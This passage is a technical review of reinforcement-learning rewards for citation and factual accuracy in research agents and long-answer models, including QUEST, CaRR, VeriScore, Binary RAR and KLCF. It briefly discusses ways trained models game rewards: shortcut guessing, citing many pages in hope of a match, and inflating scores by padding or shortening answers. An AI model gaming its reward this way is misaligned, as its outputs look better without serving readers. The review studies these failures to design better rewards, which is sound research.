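Xie and colleagues trained the main version of QUEST from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used 864 tasks with checkable answers and 269 open-ended ones. The run was much shorter than DR Tulu's, at 80 rounds and 320 updates. Qwen3-4B judged the open-ended reports, and GPT-5-mini labelled the citations. When GPT-5-mini was unavailable, DeepSeek V3.2 replaced it, so two verifiers with different error rates could have scored reports in the same group.

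The researchers compared four versions of the model to see what each stage of training contributed: the original, one with fine-tuning, one with an extra stage before fine-tuning, and the complete version with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning alone improved scores on most benchmarks with checkable answers but made the model worse than the original on open-ended tasks.

Reinforcement learning then raised the open-ended scores substantially but slightly lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, and GAIA, a test for general assistants. Xie and colleagues suggest that training for readable reports may have weakened the model's general reasoning. The comparison doesn't separate the reward's citation term from its rubric score, so the trade-off can't be attributed to either one alone.

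On tasks with checkable answers, removing the citation term from the reward would not isolate its effect, because the rubrics also contribute to the reward and can include criteria about sources, such as whether a cited page supports the item the agent found. The instructions for writing these rubrics make such criteria critical, so failing one fails the whole branch above it. An ablation would isolate the effect better on open-ended tasks, where the rubric covers instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight.

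The benchmark results also don't show whether QUEST's citations improved. The DeepResearch Bench score that Xie and colleagues report covers the same four qualities as their open-ended rubric. Their main example of a citation test is Mind2Web 2, which requires evidence from cited pages.

| Agent | Mind2Web 2 | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST-35B | 30.7 | 48.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 28.0 | 47.0 |
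| Tongyi DeepResearch | 16.7 | 40.5 |
| OpenResearcher | 14.8 | 35.4 |
| DR Tulu | 1.6 | 45.5 |

DR Tulu scored 1.6 per cent on Mind2Web 2, but its citation precision on AstaBench was 90.5. Mind2Web 2 is a poor measure of citations alone because an agent must find answers that meet every condition in a task as well as cite pages that support them. A higher score could mean better searching, better citing or both. Xie and colleagues describe DR Tulu as good at writing reports but not at tasks of this kind. In discussing the training stages, they don't mention how reinforcement learning affected its Mind2Web 2 score.

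Four human annotators ranked reports by QUEST and three other agents on 100 tasks, from best (1) to worst (4), without knowing which system wrote them. OpenAI's agent had an average rank of 1.83, Gemini's 2.09, QUEST 2.29 and Tongyi DeepResearch 3.79. The annotators judged readability, insight, comprehensiveness and instruction following, but not whether the sources supported the claims, so a report with invented evidence could have ranked well.

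Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B labelled the same 500 pairs of claims and URLs. The citation-support rates they gave to each system had a correlation of 0.93, but the test covered only three systems, too few for the correlation to mean much. The test also doesn't measure the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, which checked citations during training.

QUEST may also have learned much of its citing from its fine-tuning examples. Annotators audited 100 of the open-ended examples and passed 98 of the final reports on a standard that included high-quality citations. A model that imitates such reports could cite well before reinforcement learning begins. Comparing citation scores from before and after that stage would show how much the reward added.

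### CaRR: correct answers with a chain of evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions requiring several searches. If only the final answer is rewarded, an agent can succeed by guessing luckily, or by following one clue and ignoring the question's other conditions. Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) check whether the agent has found and cited evidence for every step.

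Suppose the question is "Which university did the founder of the company that opened a Leeds plant in 1998, and also runs one in Hull, attend?" Before training, a language model breaks it into single facts with placeholders for the names the agent must find:

1. Company A opened a plant in Leeds in 1998.
2. Company A runs a plant in Hull.
3. Person B founded Company A.
4. Person B attended University C.

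After the agent answers, a judge model, DeepSeek-v3.2, scores the final response in three stages:

- **Names.** The judge looks for the names of Company A, Person B and University C in the response. A fact counts only if the response gives every name in it.
- **Support.** Software collects the text that the agent retrieved from its cited URLs, including search snippets, opened pages and keyword matches. The judge checks whether this text fully supports each fact.
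- **Connection.** Software starts from the agent's final answer and follows the names shared by supported facts. A fact that it can't reach in this way earns nothing.

The score is 3/4 if the cited pages support every fact except the second, but only 1/4 if they support every fact except the third. The first two facts are about the company, and without evidence that Person B founded it, nothing connects them to the university, so they earn no credit. This stage stops an agent from earning credit with true facts about the wrong company.

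The researchers combine this score with a reward for a correct final answer in a version of GRPO that they call C-GRPO:

R = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (CaRR score / highest CaRR score in the group)

"Correct" is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however good its evidence. A correct answer with a CaRR score of 1/4 gets a reward of 0.775 if another rollout in the group has a perfect CaRR score.

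The effect on training depends on how many agents in the group answer correctly. Suppose four of eight agents do, two with a CaRR score of 1 and two with 1/4. The well-supported answers get an advantage of +1.23, the poorly supported ones +0.73 and the wrong ones −0.98, so poorly supported correct answers are still reinforced, but less strongly. If all eight are correct and half of them have a score of 1/4, the poorly supported answers get −1 and the policy learns to avoid them. With ordinary GRPO, the policy would learn nothing from that group because all eight rewards would be equal.

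CaRR uses text from the agent's tool calls as evidence, so a cited URL that the agent never retrieved adds no evidence. But the judge reads the text from all the cited URLs together. It doesn't check whether each citation is next to the claim it supports, and it doesn't check anything in the response that the question didn't ask about. The agent could also cite many pages hoping that one contains the evidence, so the software reads at most 20 cited URLs.

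Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each learned first from 832 example runs, then from 2,234 questions by reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. GRPO rewarded only correct answers. E-GRPO also gave wrong answers partial credit based on how many of the right intermediate names the agent had found. C-GRPO used the formula above. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks (BrowseComp, its Chinese version, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA), calculated from the published scores. The agents trained with at most 64,000 tokens of context, and the researchers tested them with 64,000 and 128,000.

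| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30B, 64,000 tokens | 30B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example runs only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| E-GRPO | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

C-GRPO beat GRPO on every benchmark with both models and both context limits, by an average of 2.6 to 8 points. With the longer limit, GRPO did slightly worse than training on the example runs alone, while C-GRPO did more than 5 points better. One explanation is that an agent that learned to stop at the first plausible answer gains little from more room to search, while one that must gather evidence for every condition can use it. Some of the smaller leads may be noise. On GAIA, the 30-billion-parameter model's lead with the shorter limit was 2.6 points, or about three questions if the test used the same 103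 text-only questions as Xie and colleagues.

The comparison isolates the CaRR reward well, because all the agents of one size started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same questions. E-GRPO is a useful second control because it also gives a finer reward than right or wrong, but without checking citations. Its results were much closer to GRPO's. However, E-GRPO refines the reward for wrong answers, while C-GRPO refines the reward for correct ones, so the two differ in more than the citation check.

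Compared with GRPO, CaRR also adds three requirements at once. The agent must name every intermediate step, cite evidence for it and connect it to the answer. Requiring the names alone might have taught the agents to check every condition. Testing CaRR without the support stage would show how much the citations contribute.

Zhang and colleagues also report that C-GRPO discouraged shortcuts, improved the citations in solutions, and carried over to open-ended research tasks. However, CaRR relies on questions built from known facts, which supply both the correct answer and the list of steps. This is a basic limitation for report writing, because a request for a report on the plastics industry, for example, comes with neither.

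### Rewards for other uses of evidence

VERITAS (the reward in *Beyond Correctness*) and Proof-of-Use also apply to agents that give short answers. Neither checks each claim in a report against its source.

RioRAG trains a model to write long answers from retrieved pages, which is closer to report writing. Software extracts the key facts from each page, combines them into a checklist and rewards the answer for agreeing with it. Combining the facts requires comparing pages, which checking one citation at a time does not. But the checklist comes from the sources instead of the writer's claims, so the reward mainly measures how much of the available information the answer covers, rather than whether its citations are accurate.

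### The three studies compared

| | DR Tulu | QUEST | CaRR with C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3, 4B and 30B |
| Output | Long reports | Short answers and long reports | Short answers with cited explanations |
| What the citation check covers | Every claim, cited or not | Cited claims only | Facts implied by the question |
| Verifier in training | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini, with DeepSeek V3.2 as a fallback | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
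| Main result | Citation precision up from 65.3 to 90.5, recall from 51.6 to 71.6 | Higher scores on open-ended tasks, slightly lower on HLE and GAIA | 2.6 to 8 points more accurate than GRPO on average |
| Effect of the check isolated? | No, both copies in the ablation had already trained with it | No | Yes for the whole CaRR reward, not for the citation part alone |
| Does the judge at evaluation resemble the one in training? | Not for citations (Gemini 2.5 Flash), but ResearchQA uses the same model | Two other models labelled citations in a separate test | Matters less, because the questions have known answers |
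| Human check of the trained model's output | None reported for citations | Blind ranking of reports that did not rate citations | The accuracy scores use known answers, not human ratings of citations |

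## Reported effects on models that write long answers without a search log

When a research agent's citations improve, the cause may be better searching, more reading or more careful writing. Models that answer from memory can't search, so only their writing can change. In this setup, the model writes several paragraphs, then software finds evidence and checks the answer against it. Two groups trained models this way with the VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards named above. A third group searched for evidence before training instead, and a fourth reran both rewards as baselines.

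Some of these studies' results don't carry over to an agent with a search log. A model without tools can only omit an uncertain fact, hedge it or guess, while an agent can look it up, so a reward that teaches omission might teach an agent to stop searching too early. These studies also count false claims, not misreported pages. Retrieval also changes the score before training. In *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), giving Qwen3-8B retrieved evidence raised its score on biographies from 39.9 to 84.4 without any training. None of the rewards below produced a gain that large on biographies.

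### Training with a VeriScore reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues began by observing that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, make more factual errors than the models they came from. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, sources supported 44.7 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55.0 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 7,000 prompts that Llama 4 had written to resemble real users' questions and factual test questions. The model first imitated its own most precise answers to 3,000 prompts, then trained with GRPO on the other 4,000, generating four answers per prompt. The main reward combined the share of supported claims with a small bonus for beating the original model's answer. The table compares the original and trained models. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

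| Questions | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory, hard questions | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
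| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer on average, and the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40. Even if supported claims had stayed at 23.5 per answer, the cut in unsupported ones would have produced at least three-quarters of the improvement. On LongFact and FAVA, the model made almost the same number of supported claims and dropped many unsupported ones. On Factory, it replaced unsupported claims with supported ones and kept the total roughly constant.

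Imitation alone reduced the number of supported claims, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its original level. The reasoning and the answers both grew longer early in training, then levelled off.

Preference training (DPO) reached nearly the same precision as GRPO, 67.8 per cent, but its win rate was much lower. The paper attributes GRPO's higher win rate to both the reward design and the use of fresh answers during training. Its ablation suggests that the reward design mattered more. GRPO with a reward for precision alone had a win rate about 6 points above DPO's, and the bonus for relevance added another 11.

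Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left out a human check because of its cost, which an earlier paper put at $4 per answer.

### Binary RAR and the general skills it preserved

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from. Both models had already finished post-training, and the researchers wanted to reduce their errors without damaging their other skills. The prompts came from real conversations with OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.1 selected those whose answers contained checkable facts.

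The researchers compared Binary RAR with four alternatives: imitating the most factual of eight answers, DPO, GRPO with a judge model's rating of overall quality, and GRPO with VeriScore. Each table cell gives the 8B model's figure first, then the 4B model's. The long answers were about people and other entities, and the short ones answered questions from PopQA (trivia) and GPQA (graduate-level science). AlpacaEval is one of the ten general benchmarks in the last column.

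| Training | Wrong claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 / 66.2 | 60.6 / 68.7 | 54.7 / 41.7 | 61.6 / 58.7 |
| Imitation | 60.9 / 63.8 | 60.2 / 69.2 | 55.7 / 41.2 | 61.2 / 57.4 |
| DPO | 53.4 / 58.7 | 57.2 / 68.5 | 53.0 / 39.6 | 61.2 / 58.1 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4 / 68.1 | 58.4 / 67.2 | 55.0 / 42.3 | 60.6 / 56.7 |
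| VeriScore | 40.6 / 46.9 | 42.3 / 62.2 | 42.2 / 38.4 | 59.6 / 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 / 37.7 | 27.6 / 41.9 | 53.9 / 43.0 | 62.2 / 58.2 |

Training on the judge's rating made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. Developers who train report writers on rubric scores alone could see the same loss of accuracy.

Models trained with binary RAR made fewer errors mainly because they made fewer claims. After training, the 8B model's biographies each contained about 16 fewer wrong claims and almost as many correct ones as before. Its AlpacaEval answers became shorter, but its raw win rate barely changed, from 59.4 per cent to 59.3.

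On short questions, the model learned to say that it didn't know. After training, it declined 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions, up from about 8 per cent. The published rates imply that wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per cent of questions and right answers from about 20 to 18 per cent, so nearly all the new refusals replaced wrong answers. The model lost more right answers on GPQA, where they fell from about 49 to 44 per cent, while wrong answers fell from 50 to 28 per cent. When the researchers told the model to guess, it did as well as before training on both sets, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

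Reasoning and coding scores changed little under any method. The average for general skills slightly overstates how well the models kept those skills, because the researchers used the same ten benchmarks to decide when to stop training. Training with VeriScore lowered the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 23 per cent, so the drop either passed the researchers' 10 per cent limit between two checkpoints or the model trained under a different rule.

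### A rerun by other researchers

Luo and colleagues used both rewards as baselines for their own method, in which a model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and writes its answer from the reliable steps. They trained five models with each reward and scored them with a version of VeriScore that runs on GPT-5.

Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a typical number for that question set, capped at 1. Both are averages over five question sets that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had also used.

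| Model | Precision: original | VeriScore | Binary RAR | Recall: original | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |

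The rerun found a gain in detail similar to the one in the original VeriScore study. Recall rose by 19 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 23 per cent rise in supported claims that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found.

The rerun disagrees sharply with the original results on precision. On these five question sets, Llama 3.1 8B's precision rose by 24 points in the original study and by 0.1 in the rerun. Binary RAR had cut Qwen3-8B's share of wrong claims by 24 points, while in the rerun the model's precision rose by 2.4 points. The conflict is clearest on biographies, which both Binary RAR studies tested. Qwen3-8B's precision there rose from 23.8 to 54.2 per cent in the original study and fell from 30.7 to 29.6 per cent in the rerun.

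For Llama 3.1 8B, the two studies differ mostly in the model's precision before training, which averaged 62.9 per cent in the rerun and 42.0 per cent in the original. After training with the VeriScore reward, precision in the rerun was within 5 points of the original result on each of the five question sets, such as 70.2 against 70.3 per cent on FAVA. GPT-5 may accept more claims than the original verifier, which could explain part of the gap before training. Luo and colleagues also taught the Llama models to reason before the main training, which may already have improved their answers.

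Neither explanation applies to the Qwen models, which could already reason. A lenient verifier can't fully explain their flat results either, because the researchers' own method raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8 per cent under the same verifier. Part of that gain came from shortening answers, by 56 to 63 per cent across the three Qwen models, and Qwen3-8B's recall fell to 73.1 per cent.

The training prompts may matter more. The researchers trained their method, and presumably the baselines, on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Such answers contain few names and dates, so a reward for factual accuracy has little to correct. The paper gives the formulas for the two baselines but not their weights or the number of training steps, and researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. The rerun shows that gains of more than 20 points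 don't appear automatically when someone else applies the formula, but it doesn't show that the rewards fail, since the data, the verifier and probably the settings all changed at once.

### KLCF: checking against what the model already knew

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, did the searching before training began. Their method, KLCF, rewards a model for stating the true facts that it could already produce and avoiding the rest. It prepares two resources:

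1. The original model answers each training prompt eight times, with settings that make the answers vary.
2. A small model extracts the claims, and Qwen2.5-72B labels each one as supported, refuted or lacking evidence after reading passages from Wikipedia.
3. Software removes duplicates and minor facts from the supported claims, which leaves a checklist of about 11 facts per prompt.
4. A copy of the original model learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

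During training, another model marks each checklist fact as stated correctly, contradicted or missing. The reward is

R = κ × recall + γ × precision + μ × truthfulness + smaller terms for general quality, format and length

Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Precision is the same share with omitted facts left out of the count. Truthfulness is the average score that the model in the fourth step gives to all the claims in the answer. If an answer states six of 11 facts correctly, contradicts one and omits four, its recall is 0.55 and its precision is 0.86. If its claims also have an average truthfulness score of 0.90, the three main terms add up to 0.80 under the paper's preferred weights of 1/4 for recall, 1/4 for precision and 1/2 for truthfulness.

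The truthfulness model is a weak point. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, it correctly classified 83.5 per cent of a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. It was also not trained on claims that lacked evidence, although these outnumbered refuted claims by more than four to one. Invented details about obscure subjects are likely to be claims of this kind.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B from its base version, without imitation learning. The table shows how the weights affected the results. FActScore is the share of supported claims in biographies. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

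| Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | |
| FActScore, with retrieval | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| KLCF, preferred weights | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

The win rate tracked the amount of detail in the answers more closely than their accuracy. Answers from the model trained on the checklist alone won 95 per cent of comparisons, although they were slightly less precise than the original model's, and the most precise answers usually lost. A win rate of 94.6 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the answers would serve readers better.

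KLCF's gain also came largely from longer answers, which grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during training. LongFact recall counts supported claims up to 64, so the published averages imply that training raised supported claims per answer from roughly 39 to 50 and unsupported claims from roughly 18 to 21. On another benchmark, LongWiki, the model made fewer errors. Unsupported claims fell from about 28 to 18, while supported claims stayed at about 21 or 22.

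In one published example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney and gave the wrong birth date, Oxford college and American law school. After KLCF training, it got all three right but also added several paragraphs of general praise, including statements that she speaks at international forums and collaborates with international legal bodies.

KLCF also worked at other model sizes, raising FActScore from 36.6 to 55.0 per cent for the 7B model and from 40.0 to 59.3 per cent for the 32B model. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the claims used to train the truthfulness model and scored the finished answers, relying mainly on Wikipedia each time.

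Part of KLCF's lead over FActScore comes from rewarding detail. When Li, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for the number of claims to the FActScore reward and trained a fine-tuned model on it, the model's combined score for precision and recall on LongFact was 68.5, compared with 69.2 for KLCF. The scores were 24.7 against 24.2 on the hard Factory questions and 61.0 against 65.1 on LongWiki. KLCF's clearer advantage is speed. Its reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore, so the time saved would make up for KLCF's 20 hours of preparation in about 80 steps.

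The main obstacle to using KLCF for a report writer is that it is designed to teach no new facts. A research agent has to find facts that the model doesn't know, and a truthfulness model built on the policy's memory would tend to give those facts lower scores.

### Binary and continuous rewards compared

The best evidence for a binary reward is an experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues. Models trained with Binary RAR made fewer wrong claims than models trained with VeriScore, and their AlpacaEval scores fell far less. On long answers, Binary RAR's lead was 9 points for the 4B model but only 3 for the 8B model, nearly all of it from biographies.

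The loss of quality that Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute to continuous rewards may come from rewarding precision without anything to balance it. Their VeriScore baseline, as they describe it, had no term for relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used a continuous reward, but their relevance bonus prevented a similar loss. Among KLCF's baselines, the fine-tuned model won 29.6 per cent of comparisons on LongFact after training on FActScore alone and 70.3 per cent when the reward also counted claims.

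Luo and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as including terms for detail and relevance. Averaged over their five models, VeriScore reached a precision of 59.6 and a recall of 77.3, and Binary RAR reached 59.7 and 77.2. These similar results are weak evidence that the rewards are equally good, because neither moved precision far from its starting average of 59.5.

In the original studies, Binary RAR removed more than half of the claims in biographies while keeping the correct ones, whereas the VeriScore reward with a relevance bonus removed errors and added supported claims. Chatbot users often want a short, accurate answer, but someone who asks for a research report usually also wants coverage, which Binary RAR does not reward.
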